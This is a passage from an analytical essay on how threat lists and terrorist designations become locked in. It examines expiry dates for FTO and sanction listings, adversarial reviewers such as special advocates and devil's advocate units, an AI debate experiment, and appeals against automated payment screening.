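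The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) gives the date of every listing and removal, which makes it possible to count both periods:

| | October 1997 to 17 December 2004 | 18 December 2004 to 11 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Lapses after two years | Lasts until revoked |
| Groups added | 44 | 58 |
| Groups removed | 5 | 16 |
| Average length of the list | About 30 | About 57 |
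| Removals per year, as a share of the list | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The removal rate was slightly higher when designations expired. At the later rate, the first period would have had about three removals instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The timing of the removals is better evidence that expiry dates had some effect. All five early removals fell exactly on a two-year anniversary, three in October 1999 and two in October 2001. Expiry forced officials to decide, but they nearly always renewed. The 28 groups listed on 8 October 1997 went through three rounds of renewal before the law changed. Over those rounds officials made 76 decisions and let five designations lapse, or about one in fifteen. In the last round, in 2003, they renewed all 23 that remained.

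In October 2001 Congress also widened the criterion for designation, so that a group could qualify if it "retains the capability and intent" to engage in terrorism. Officials could then renew the designation of a group that had stopped its attacks, and they removed no groups between that amendment and 2009. The attacks of 11 September had also made any removal harder to defend. The 2004 law shifted the burden of proof from the Secretary, who had needed to find that the old circumstances still existed, to the petitioning group, which now has to show that they have changed.

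Access to the courts also narrowed. Each renewal had given a group a new chance to sue, and Iranian opposition groups used it repeatedly. Since 2004 a group has had to petition before it can sue. The change did save officials the work of assembling a full record on every group every two years.

Older listings have also been removed more often than newer ones. Twelve of the 16 removals since 2004 were of groups listed before the law changed, and only four of the 58 groups added since then have come off. Of the original 28 groups, 13 were still listed in September 2025, including the long-defeated Tamil Tigers. That implies a half-life of about 25 years for the original listings.

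### What finally removed a group

The five-yearly review can work, but slowly. On 20 May 2022 the State Department removed from the list five groups it believed were defunct: Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway; the Basque separatists of ETA; Gama'a al-Islamiyya in Egypt; the Israeli extremist group Kahane Chai; and a small jihadist coalition around Jerusalem. The first four had been listed for more than 24 years. ETA had announced its dissolution in 2018.

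A court deadline worked faster. The People's Mojahedin, the Iranian group that won its American case in 2010, was still waiting for a new decision two years later. In June 2012 the appeals court gave the Secretary of State four months to decide and said it would otherwise cancel the designation. The Secretary revoked the designation on 28 September, a few days before the deadline.

Other removals followed changes in policy. The designation of Yemen's Houthi movement took effect on 19 January 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term. The Biden administration revoked it four weeks later because it could harm aid deliveries, and the second Trump administration restored it in March 2025. Officials removed the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia in December 2021, five years after the group's peace agreement with the government, and on the same day listed two factions that were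 still fighting.

The revocation for Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham on 8 July 2025 came after the group had taken power in Syria. It did not end American sanctions on the group, because a separate designation as a global terrorist organization remained. Secretary of State Marco Rubio ended that designation only on 24 August 2026, citing the Syrian government's actions against ISIS and other groups, according to the law firm Willkie's briefing *U.S. removes Syria from State Sponsor of Terrorism list* (2026). He also removed Syria from the list of state sponsors of terrorism after a mandatory 45-day notice to Congress, according to *Syria No Longer Designated State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026) from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Responding to one change of circumstances took three separate acts over thirteen months, and sanctions can outlast the reasons for them if officials forget a duplicate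 designation.

The list had 81 groups in September 2025 and has grown quickly since. *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026), a chart from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, shows eighteen additions and one removal since June 2025. Many of the new groups are drug cartels and gangs. Verza's *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* (Associated Press, 13 November 2026) reported that the administration had listed 22 Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups. The total is therefore around a hundred, and at the removal rate since 2004, only one or two groups a year would come off the list.

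### How often renewal ends a measure

Other systems with renewal dates have similar records. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice continuing it. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents had continued it 46 times by the end of 2025. The Brennan Center for Justice has found that roughly half of all emergencies declared under the Act are still in force. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress mostly ignored this duty for four decades.

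The European Union reviews its terrorist list at least every six months. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the EU listed in 2002, has been through nearly fifty reviews. It announced its dissolution in May 2025, and American officials still had it on their list in July 2026. They may be right to wait for proof that the fighters have disarmed, but a review every six months does not guarantee a prompt decision when the facts change.

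Renewing the EU's sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine requires the agreement of every member state. In March 2025 the EU renewed about 2,400 listings, let four lapse and removed three people who had died. Those seven removals were about 0.3% of the list, though few entries had become outdated because the war was still going on. Some of the removals came after Hungary threatened to block the renewal. In December 2025, the other governments used an emergency clause, which requires only a qualified majority, to freeze about €210 billion in Russian central bank assets without a vote every six months. They had good reason to remove the expiry date, since a single government could otherwise have released the money by vetoing a renewal.

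The broadest evidence on renewal rates comes from ordinary government agencies. Thirty-six American states passed sunset laws from 1976 onwards. These laws close an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to keep it. A 1982 survey by the advocacy group Common Cause found that legislatures had closed about one in five of the agencies they reviewed, changed about a third, and kept the rest much as they were. Many of the closed agencies were minor boards with few defenders. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey in *Public Administration Review* found that about a third of the states had since repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because reviews cost more than they saved.

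Security powers sometimes lapse. In 2007 the Canadian House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing two powers from its 2001 anti-terrorism law, which allowed preventive arrest and compulsory questioning. The opposition Liberals, who had passed the law while in government, voted to let them end. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013. In the United States, three surveillance powers in the Patriot Act expired in March 2020 after Congress had extended them several times. In both countries the powers ended when the two sides could not agree on new terms, which is when an expiry date has the most effect.

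### Time limits for British bans

British bans on terrorist organizations have no expiry date, although the law they come from was meant to be temporary. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. The Act banned the Irish Republican Army and had to be renewed every six months at first, and later every year. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for 25 years, then replaced it with the permanent Terrorism Act 2000.

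In the early 2010s, David Anderson, the government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, recommended that each ban expire after a set period unless Parliament approved it again. He also reported that the Home Office's own reviews had shown that as many as 14 banned groups no longer met the legal test. The government rejected time limits and chose to reconsider bans only when someone applied. It lifted three bans in the rest of that decade. The Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, a panel of lawyers and other experts chaired by the former Northern Ireland chief justice Declan Morgan, also proposed time-limited bans in its final report of November 2025.

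The government's position has some merit. A ban could lapse because of a crowded parliamentary timetable, and the group could present the lapse as an admission that it had been right. Preparing cases for about eighty organizations would also take officials away from current threats. But the Home Office had already done the reviews that identified the 14 groups, and no rule required it to act on the findings.

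Parliament's voting rules would matter too. In July 2025 the government proposed banning Palestine Action in the same order as two violent foreign extremist groups, and the House of Commons approved all three bans by 385 votes to 26. Members who objected only to the ban on Palestine Action could not vote against it separately. If renewals were bundled in the same way, a doubtful ban could survive for decades alongside others that nobody wants to lift.

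### When renewal becomes routine

The usual objection to expiry dates is that renewal becomes a formality, because officials fear being blamed for letting a measure lapse. Repeated renewal can make a weak measure look stronger, since its defenders can point to dozens of decisions in its favor. Critics also argue that sunset clauses make harsh laws easier to pass, because hesitant legislators can tell themselves the law is only temporary.

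One remedy is to require fresh evidence. In July 2017, in cases about Hamas and the Tamil Tigers, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU could not keep a group listed merely because an old national decision against it was still in force. If too much time had passed for that decision to show a continuing risk, the authorities had to rely on more recent facts. They lost the Tamil Tigers case because they had not properly addressed the group's military defeat. Both groups stayed on the list under later decisions, so the ruling mainly improved the reasons given for listing them.

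Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that the majority needed to continue a state of emergency should rise over time. The legislature would need a simple majority at first, 60% two months later, 70% after another two months, and 80% from then on. If 65 of 100 legislators supported an emergency throughout, the emergency would end at the third vote. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

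A rising majority requirement makes a measure harder to renew as it ages, even if the threat has not weakened. At 80%, any 21 members could end a measure that was still needed, or demand concessions for keeping it, as Hungary did in the EU. That may be acceptable for a general emergency, which affects everyone and should be rare. It would be a poor rule for hundreds of individual list entries, because no legislature could study each case and a rising standard of proof would serve the same purpose with less bargaining.

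A new decision-maker can also help, because someone who did not make the original decision has less reason to defend it. The Houthi revocation in 2021 fits this pattern, but two other cases do not. In the Canadian vote of 2007, the new government wanted to renew the powers, and the party that had passed them voted to let them end. Carter's successors from both parties have renewed the Iran emergency every year. A new official with the same incentives and advisers will probably make the same choice. Giving the renewal decision to a body that would not be blamed for attacks, or requiring that body's public advice first, seems more promising than waiting for an election.

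### Expiry, voting and the causes of lock-in

An expiry date most directly addresses default retention, because someone must then act to keep an entry on the list. The American figures suggest that expiry has a small effect when the official who made the designation also decides on renewal. A duty to review without automatic expiry is weaker still. Under such a duty, ETA stayed on the list for four years after it had dissolved.

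Reverse consensus works well against a removal veto, but only if someone neutral triggers it, so most people under UN sanctions get no benefit from it. Expiry dates also defeat a removal veto, but they let anyone who wants the measure to end, for whatever reason, veto its renewal. Renewal by a qualified majority would avoid both problems, although a government that wants to protect its own listing is unlikely to propose it.

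Neither rule reduces sunk investment, and agencies with a stake in a measure often get rid of its expiry date. Congress did this for the terrorist list in 2004, Parliament for its temporary terrorism law in 2000, and EU governments for the Russian assets in 2025. In each case, the people who had to keep renewing the measure had practical reasons to end the repeated renewals. An expiry clause in an ordinary statute therefore lasts only as long as those who have to comply with it are willing to keep doing so.

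Missing evidence is the hardest cause to address with expiry dates, because a renewal date requires a decision but produces no new facts. Suspending a measure before ending it can produce some. The EU suspended its sanctions on the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia in September 2016, when the peace agreement was signed, and removed the group from its sanctions list about a year later.

The group in the earlier example had a 45% chance of being dangerous after ten quiet years under sanctions. Another quiet year under sanctions would hardly change that estimate, but a quiet year without them would lower it to 36%. However, the chance of an attack during a year without sanctions would be about 13%, compared with 1% under sanctions. Suspending sanctions is a reasonable test for a group that has disarmed under outside supervision, or where the feared harm is small and reversible. For a group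 that may be planning mass murder, officials need to find evidence another way.

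## Reviewers whose job is to argue against the definition

A reviewer can find missing evidence without suspending a measure by searching the existing files for signs that the designation is wrong. In adversarial review, the reviewer's job is to argue against the proposal. From 1587, for example, the Catholic Church had an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints.

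How much an opponent can achieve depends on what triggers the review, who appoints the opponent, which files the opponent can read, who receives the objection, and whether the designator has to answer it. Four working systems handle these points differently:

| | Trigger | Who appoints | Files | Who receives the objection | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK special advocates | Government wants to use secret evidence in court | Attorney General, usually following the excluded person's choice | The secret evidence in the case | The judge | Yes, in court |
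| US surveillance-court advocates | A new or significant legal question, or a yearly program approval | The court | Whatever the court considers relevant | The court | If the court asks |
| Israeli devil's advocate unit | The unit's own judgment | Military intelligence | Military intelligence assessments and reports | The intelligence chief and senior decision makers | No known duty |
| UK Independent Reviewer | A yearly duty, or a minister's request | Home Secretary | Secret documents, and interviews with officials | Home Secretary, then Parliament | By custom |

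### Lawyers who cannot consult their clients

Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who argue against secret evidence in British courts on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. *Al-Libi v Home Office* (Chamberlain, 2026), a High Court judgment, describes the arrangement. An advocate represents the excluded person's interests but does not answer to him or take his instructions. Once she has read the secret evidence, she normally needs permission to discuss the case with him. If a report places him at a meeting in Karachi, she can challenge the report's reasoning but cannot simply ask him where he was that day.

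At first, some terrorism suspects refused to deal with these lawyers. The Attorney General, who appointed the lawyers, also advised the ministers detaining the suspects. In 2005 a parliamentary committee recommended letting excluded people choose from a list of cleared lawyers, and nearly all have done so since. A separate support office followed in 2006, staffed by government lawyers but meant to work independently of the government's legal team.

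How much an advocate can achieve depends on how much of the file she can see. In a case about the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears immigration and citizenship cases involving national security, the government had to disclose the material an assessment's author had used to justify its conclusions, according to Counsel's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission*. An advocate who saw only the finished assessment could check its logic but not whether the sources supported it.

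The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts cases under the 2013 law that extended secret evidence to ordinary civil courts. In the year to June 2025, ministers made twelve applications to use the procedure and another party made one. Judges approved sixteen applications, some from earlier years, and nobody asked them to revoke an approval. They gave five secret and six open final judgments on the substance of cases. The figures do not show how often an advocate changed the result.

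The successes that do become public are mostly about disclosure. In the High Court's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), special advocates for Afghan families reached an agreement with the inquiry's chair that gave the claimant an open summary of some of the secret material. In the Al-Libi case, a Guantanamo detainee is suing the British government for alleged complicity in his torture. His advocate Rachel Toney drew on her papers from an earlier case about similar allegations, and in December 2025 won rulings on how widely the government must search its files.

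Her success made those papers a target. On 20 January 2026, while she was away, government staff went to her chambers, including a member of the legal team opposing her client. They opened her safe, removed files from the earlier case and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. The day before, a lawyer at the Secret Intelligence Service had raised the possibility of reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

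Mr Justice Chamberlain found there had never been any basis for suggesting she had acted improperly. He also criticized security staff for claiming they could take back her notes at any time, the support office for failing to resist, and everyone involved for giving too little thought to confidential notes and to papers from other cases in the same safe. But he did not find an improper motive, because he accepted that there were general security reasons for wanting the material back. The staff had sealed it in tamper-proof bags, no opposing lawyer read it, and the government returned it in February and apologized.

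The government promised new rules on collecting such material, but its earlier responses to criticism of the procedure were slow. The procedure began in June 2013. Parliament had required an independent review as soon as practicable after five years, according to the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*. The review came out in November 2022, and ministers responded in May 2024.

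### An outside voice in the surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves requests to spy on suspected agents of foreign powers, and it normally hears only from the government. In 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, Congress passed a law that lets the court hear outside advocates. The court must appoint one when it thinks a request raises a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds that appointing one would be inappropriate.

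According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the government made 352 applications in 2024, not counting requests to approve a large program that collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The court and its appeals court made seven appointments, involving five people. Even if each had concerned a different application, advocates would have appeared in only 2%. The judges never found an appointment inappropriate that year, so the number is low mainly because they thought few requests raised new questions. They refused no application outright, but they modified or partly denied about a quarter of the requests they decided, nearly all without an advocate.

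Advocates have made a difference when they have appeared. In October 2018, after hearing from several, a judge found that the FBI's rules for searching the warrantless program's data for Americans' communications did not satisfy the law. The court of review largely agreed in 2019, and the FBI then had to record its reasons for such searches before reading the results.

This trigger can lock in a broad reading of the law. Once the court has accepted the reading, it is no longer new, so later requests can rely on it without an advocate, even if the original reasoning was poor or circumstances have changed. Congress partly corrected this in April 2024 by telling the court to appoint an advocate for its regular approval of the warrantless program, even when no new legal question arises. The court can decline if an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

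### The Israeli devil's advocate

Israel's military intelligence directorate set up its devil's advocate unit in 1974, according to the magazine Al Majalla, after failing to foresee the Egyptian attack that opened the Yom Kippur War. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division that the unit criticized, described its officers as experienced and respected. They wrote papers countering the division's assessments and sent them directly to the intelligence chief and all major decision makers. They also examined dangerous scenarios that the defense establishment thought unlikely.

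The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes a television report on the unit's work before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The prevailing assessment was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The unit's head sent papers to senior military and political decision makers on 21 and 26 September, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He made the same case at a strategy session on the 26th and to the intelligence chief on the 27th, but the assessment did not change.

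The account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had strong reason to stress that he had been right. Still, the two papers were dated and went to many recipients. The unit could think independently and had direct access to the top, but people who disagreed with it did not have to explain why.

Other dissenters were no more successful. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe a sergeant who warned that Hamas had already practiced its attack plan. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." They conclude that Israeli intelligence had few processes that could credibly challenge established assumptions, although the devil's advocate unit had existed for almost fifty years. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, points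 out that, unlike in 1973, no senior figure had been pressing a different view for months.

A 2023 book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza helps explain the gap. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, they found that the unit's effectiveness closely followed how much the intelligence chief trusted its head. Open confrontation also damaged relations with the analysts, who could then leave the unit out of everyday discussions. The unit was tiny compared with the organization it had to check, so it could read only a small part of the material.

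In this case the opponent argued that officials were underestimating a threat. Outside critics can also exaggerate one, so adversarial review does not necessarily make a definition narrower. In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of hawkish experts, known as Team B, the same intelligence on the Soviet Union that its own analysts had used. The panel accused the analysts of complacency, but many of its own claims about Soviet weapons later turned out to be wrong.

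### A reviewer with the right to publish

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is usually a senior barrister who works part-time and can return to private practice afterwards. The reviewer has security clearance, reads secret documents, questions officials and reports every year on how the terrorism laws work. The Home Secretary must present the report to Parliament. The job has grown to cover laws against hostile states, and the reviewer's *Annual Report on State Threat Legislation in 2024* is the first review of the National Security Act 2023.

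Unlike a special advocate, the reviewer has no duty to take the other side and sometimes agrees with the government. But he can examine the criterion itself, which litigation over a single list entry seldom reaches. Four recommendations on what the law should treat as a threat give a mixed record:

- In 2014 David Anderson proposed that an act aimed at a government should count as terrorism only if it was meant to coerce, compel or undermine that government. Ministers kept the broader word "influence".
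- Ministers also rejected Anderson's proposal for expiry dates on bans.
- In March 2025 Jonathan Hall, the current reviewer, advised against widening the definition of terrorism after a teenager with no clear ideology murdered three girls in Southport. The government left it alone.
- In May 2025 Hall recommended a power similar to a ban for organizations backed by hostile states, and ministers agreed to create one.

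Ministers rejected the two proposals that would have narrowed existing powers and accepted the one that created a new power. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the two men advised different governments. But officials lose less by accepting advice that leaves their powers intact. Hall's advice after Southport probably affected the outcome, because the Prime Minister had just suggested that the law might need to change.

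The reviewer's main advantage over a special advocate or an intelligence officer is that his reports are published. Lawyers and members of Parliament can quote them years later, as they still do with Anderson's findings on outdated bans. Ministers can reject a recommendation, but they have to do so in public.

### What the experiments found

Management researchers have tested assigned opposition in the laboratory since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, participants, often students, receive a business case and an expert's recommendation. Some also receive a critique of the recommendation (devil's advocacy) or a full counterproposal built on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Researchers then compare the quality of decisions made with and without this opposition.

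In a 1990 meta-analysis of these experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice alone, while dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over it. This is modest support for having someone attack a proposal, and it suggests that the opponent does not need to have an alternative ready. But the participants were seeing the recommendation for the first time and had no reputation invested in it, unlike officials reviewing their own threat list.

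Later studies compared assigned opponents with people who really disagreed. In the best-known one, published by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers in 2001, one group member argued against the majority, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. Groups with a devil's advocate were told that she privately agreed with her assigned position, that she disagreed with it, or nothing about her views. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the other three. Even a devil's advocate known to believe her own argument was less effective, perhaps because the group could treat her argument as a performance.

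In a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with further arguments for what they already believed. Those who heard a sincere dissenter thought more about both sides of the question.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reported similar results in a 2002 study of about 200 employees and managers. Groups had to make a business decision and could first choose further articles to read. Groups whose members had actually disagreed from the start chose a less one-sided set of articles than groups that relied on an assigned devil's advocate.

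Tests on professionals are rarer and less encouraging. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to solve a problem with or without a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and it may have made judgments less consistent. The analysts also skipped some of its steps. A 2016 RAND study found that American intelligence agencies had done little to evaluate such techniques, though reports that used them considered a wider range of outcomes.

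These results apply only partly to threat definitions. The groups met briefly, and the studies of dissent mainly measured how original people's ideas were or how balanced their reading was. Originality and balanced reading may not lead to a correct judgment about a dangerous organization. Sincere dissent may not either, since Team B's members were entirely sincere. Still, the experiments suggest that an institution should look for people who already doubt a definition before assigning someone to pretend to doubt it.

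### When opposition becomes a ritual

George Ball, a senior State Department official under President Lyndon Johnson, sincerely opposed escalating the war in Vietnam and repeatedly argued against it. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House at the time, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues came to treat him as their devil's advocate. They invited him to speak, felt that they had heard the other side, and continued as before.

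Suppose 10% of definitions are wrong, and a sincere reviewer objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. When she objects, the chance that the definition is wrong rises from 10% to 40%. An assigned opponent objects to every definition, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 10%. Only the content of the argument can change it, and a busy official may not read the argument.

The larger danger is that officials will become too confident in a definition that survives review. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a definition is wrong, and a reviewer finds nothing against it. If officials believe the reviewer would have caught 80% of errors, they should lower their estimate to about 8%. If the reviewer would have caught only 10%, the right figure is about 28%. Officials who overrate a weak reviewer can therefore end up with a less accurate estimate than if there had been no review.

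Kuperwasser's 2007 paper unintentionally shows how the existence of a devil's advocate unit can become an argument against further reform. Critics feared that placing Israel's main intelligence agency inside the army would narrow its thinking, and they wanted to move national assessments elsewhere. Kuperwasser replied that the agency's culture of openness, its devil's advocate unit and the right of any analyst to file a dissenting memo were enough to prevent narrow thinking, although he noted that analysts seldom wrote such memos.

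Several features make a ritual less likely, though none is enough alone. The first is that the reviewer's career does not depend on the designator. The Independent Reviewer can go back to his law practice, and special advocates have other clients, but the threat to report Toney to her regulator shows that a government can still put pressure on an outsider. An officer who hopes for promotion within the organization he criticizes is much more exposed to such pressure.

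Reviewers also need the evidence behind an assessment and enough staff to read it. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, a former head of the Israeli unit has argued that strategic warning must rest on all available sources, not on selected raw reports. An argument that a threat has passed must meet the same standard. A reviewer who sees only the documents behind the designator's conclusion will rarely find the ones that contradict it.

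If the reviewer has a right to publish, other people can take up an objection that the designator has ignored. Where secrecy rules out publication, the reviewer could report to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. The drawback of publishing, as at the UN, is that officials may share less with the reviewer.

The easiest feature to adopt is a duty to reply in writing. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, created during the Vietnam War, lets diplomats send objections to the department's leadership, which should give a substantive answer within 30 to 60 working days. The channel also avoids the problem of assigned opposition, because the people who use it believe their own objections. In July 2021 a group of diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The reply can still be a formality, but officials have to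 identify which part of the argument they reject, and if they turn out to be wrong, a later inquiry can see why. Nobody who received the Israeli unit's papers in September 2023 appears to have been required to reply in this way.

### Two AI systems and a judge

Many review bodies are too small to challenge every entry on a list, but AI systems could argue against entries for very little money. In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, two AI systems argued opposite sides of disputed factual claims about COVID-19 before human judges who held either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about the pandemic. For comparison, other judges discussed a claim with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

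Judges who heard the debate were right about 70% of the time, roughly ten percentage points more than those with a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7 among the skeptics. AI judges that imitated people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a role.

A reviewer deciding whether a list entry is still justified has a similar task, because she arrives with beliefs and has to weigh two cases on evidence she cannot fully check. The AI debaters argued assigned sides, as devil's advocates do, and the method still helped. Unlike participants in the experiments with groups, the judge heard two advocates and had no colleagues to agree with. The smaller gain among skeptics is a concern because debate may help least when the official's own mistaken belief created the problem.

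The experiment used public claims with answers that scientists had largely settled. The evidence behind a threat list is often secret and one-sided, and nobody may ever learn the right answer. Two AI systems given the same incomplete file would have the same gaps, and if one company built both, they might miss the same weaknesses. For now, AI debate looks most useful for finding entries that deserve human review and recording which arguments the officials could not answer.

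### Adversarial review and the causes of lock-in

Adversarial review reduces default retention only if something triggers it regularly. A special advocate appears only when someone is in court, and a devil's advocate with a small staff has to choose a few subjects. The Independent Reviewer's yearly duty is more regular. In the earlier example, an entry had a 1% chance of removal each year, partly because the available evidence supported removal in only 50% of cases. If a skilled opponent raised that share to 80%, the yearly chance of removal would be 1.6% and the half-life would fall from 69 years to 43. If the opponent also forced the question every year, the half-life would be about eight years.

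None of these reviewers has a vote, so a veto on removal remains in place. An opponent has real power only when arguing before a body that can overrule whoever made the designation, as special advocates and surveillance-court advocates do. The Independent Reviewer can report that a ban is out of date but cannot lift it.

Outside reviewers partly reduce the problem of sunk investment, since they have not built their careers on the definition. Reviewers inside an agency face pressure not to object, because every objection adds work for colleagues whose help they may need later. Review is also easiest before a measure takes effect, when officials have invested little in it, but there is less evidence then about how it works.

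Reviewers who argue against a definition can help most when the problem is missing evidence, provided they can read secret files. A court can rule against an official who withholds evidence, and a petitioner can add his own account, but neither shows an outsider what the government knows. In the earlier example, a group under sanctions was still 45% likely to be dangerous after ten quiet years. Suppose a reviewer searches the files for recent money transfers, contacts and plans, and would find them 80% of the time if the group were dangerous. If she finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 14%. The sanctions can stay in force during the search.

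The result depends on what the agency collected. If it stopped watching the group years ago, or relied on informants paid to report danger, the search might succeed only 20% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the estimate only to 40%. In that case the reviewer needs the power to order new inquiries, which none of the four systems clearly provides. What a special advocate learns also usually stays within one secret case, so the next advocate who encounters the same informant may have to discover again that the informant is unreliable.

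## Building challenge into automated decisions

A special advocate may spend weeks on one person's file. Software that screens payments, parcels or posts can apply a threat definition millions of times a day, so no office could assign someone to challenge every flag. The people flagged can make some of these challenges themselves, because they have information about their own cases that the software lacks. Contestability means that people affected by a decision system can dispute its decisions and have them changed.

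### A thousand false flags a day

Imagine that banks screen 1,000,000 payments a day for terrorist financing, and that 10 of these payments are real threats. The software has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the real threats. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it lets through 99.9% of the harmless payments. An average day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9.9 | 0.1 |
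| Harmless payments | About 1,000 | About 998,990 |

Only about 1% of the flags are correct. Harmless payments outnumber threats by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. Cutting that error rate by 90% would still leave about ten false flags for every true one.

Now suppose that each flag freezes a payment, that a fifth of flagged customers appeal, and that reviewers decide 90% of appeals correctly. The reviewers release about 180 harmless payments a day. Nearly nine in ten appeals succeed, but more than 800 harmless payments a day stay frozen, mostly because the customers never appealed. The reviewers also release a real threat about once every five days, twice as often as the software misses one. A careless appeals office could therefore do more damage than the threats the software misses.

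Appeals don't reveal missed threats, because people don't appeal payments that went through. If a faulty update cut sensitivity to 50%, five threats a day would pass instead of one every ten days, but the number of appeals and their success rate would hardly change. Spot checks on unflagged payments would not help much either, because at the original sensitivity reviewers would have to examine about ten million of them to expect to find one missed threat.

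Planted test cases reveal missed threats better than appeals do. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Without such tests, reviewers relying on appeals would see many reasons to narrow the threat definition and none to widen it.

### What a contestable system contains

Research on contestable AI has produced a design framework with five features for the system itself and six practices for the organization that builds and runs it. This is how the features might look in payment screening:

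| Feature | In payment screening |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | The software can hold a payment but not confiscate it, and a second system outside the bank checks each flag |
| Interactive control | Bank staff can add context and override a flag |
| Explanations | The customer learns that software made the decision, why the bank thinks it justified, and how to contest it |
| Human review on request | A reviewer with authority to change the decision answers the customer's arguments, and groups can appeal together |
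| Tools for outside scrutiny | Researchers and charities can see how the bank built the system and how often it is wrong |

The practices cover the system's whole life. Before building anything, developers assess the likely harm and decide who will be able to contest what. During design, they bring in the people the system will affect and let them argue over which data and categories to use, an approach researchers call agonistic. They test the system with those people's feedback before launch and monitor it afterwards for unfair results and misuse. They also train the staff who use it and give outside bodies enough access to check it.

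The agonistic approach matters most for a threat definition because it allows people to object before anyone is committed to the definition. A charity that sends money into war zones could explain why "small transfers to conflict regions" is a poor category before the bank freezes its first payment. The framework is a list of promising features drawn from a small number of academic papers, many of which proposed ideas that nobody had tested in practice.

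Adding a human reviewer does little if she sees only the software's output or has no authority to overrule it. Reviewers can also be more biased than the software, so an organization should compare the accuracy of both.

How reviewers handle an appeal affects whether people accept the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a say and the authority has treated them neutrally and respectfully and explained itself clearly. In a 2023 paper, Henrietta Lyons, Tim Miller and Eduardo Velloso reported a general preference for human over algorithmic review. People may prefer a less accurate review, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether it catches mistakes.

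### Evidence that can overturn a flag

A customer also needs evidence that the flag is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what would count. In their account, a decision-maker wants to know a hidden fact, such as whether a customer is financing terrorism. It estimates the probability from data and acts if the estimate is above a threshold. The software flags the customer when

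p̂(x̃) > τ

The system flags a customer when p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file, p̂ is the model's probability estimate and τ is the threshold. By the decision-maker's own standards, the flag is correct only if p(x) > τ, where x is the customer's true data and p is the true probability for people with those data. An appeal can therefore challenge the model, the data on file, or the decision to consider only those data.

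A customer can challenge the model by showing that equally accurate models disagree about her. Developers' arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the training, can produce models with the same overall accuracy but different answers about one person. Suppose a developer trains 100 such models, and 70 flag a customer while 30 clear her. If the flag is right, 30 models are wrong about her, and if it is mistaken, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

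Freiesleben and colleagues think such disagreement can be enough to reverse a decision. That seems too strong for a threat list. The 30% describes the process of picking a model, and once the bank's model has flagged the customer, most of the equally good models agree with it. Disagreement is a better reason to send the case to a person than to reverse the decision, especially if the models split almost evenly.

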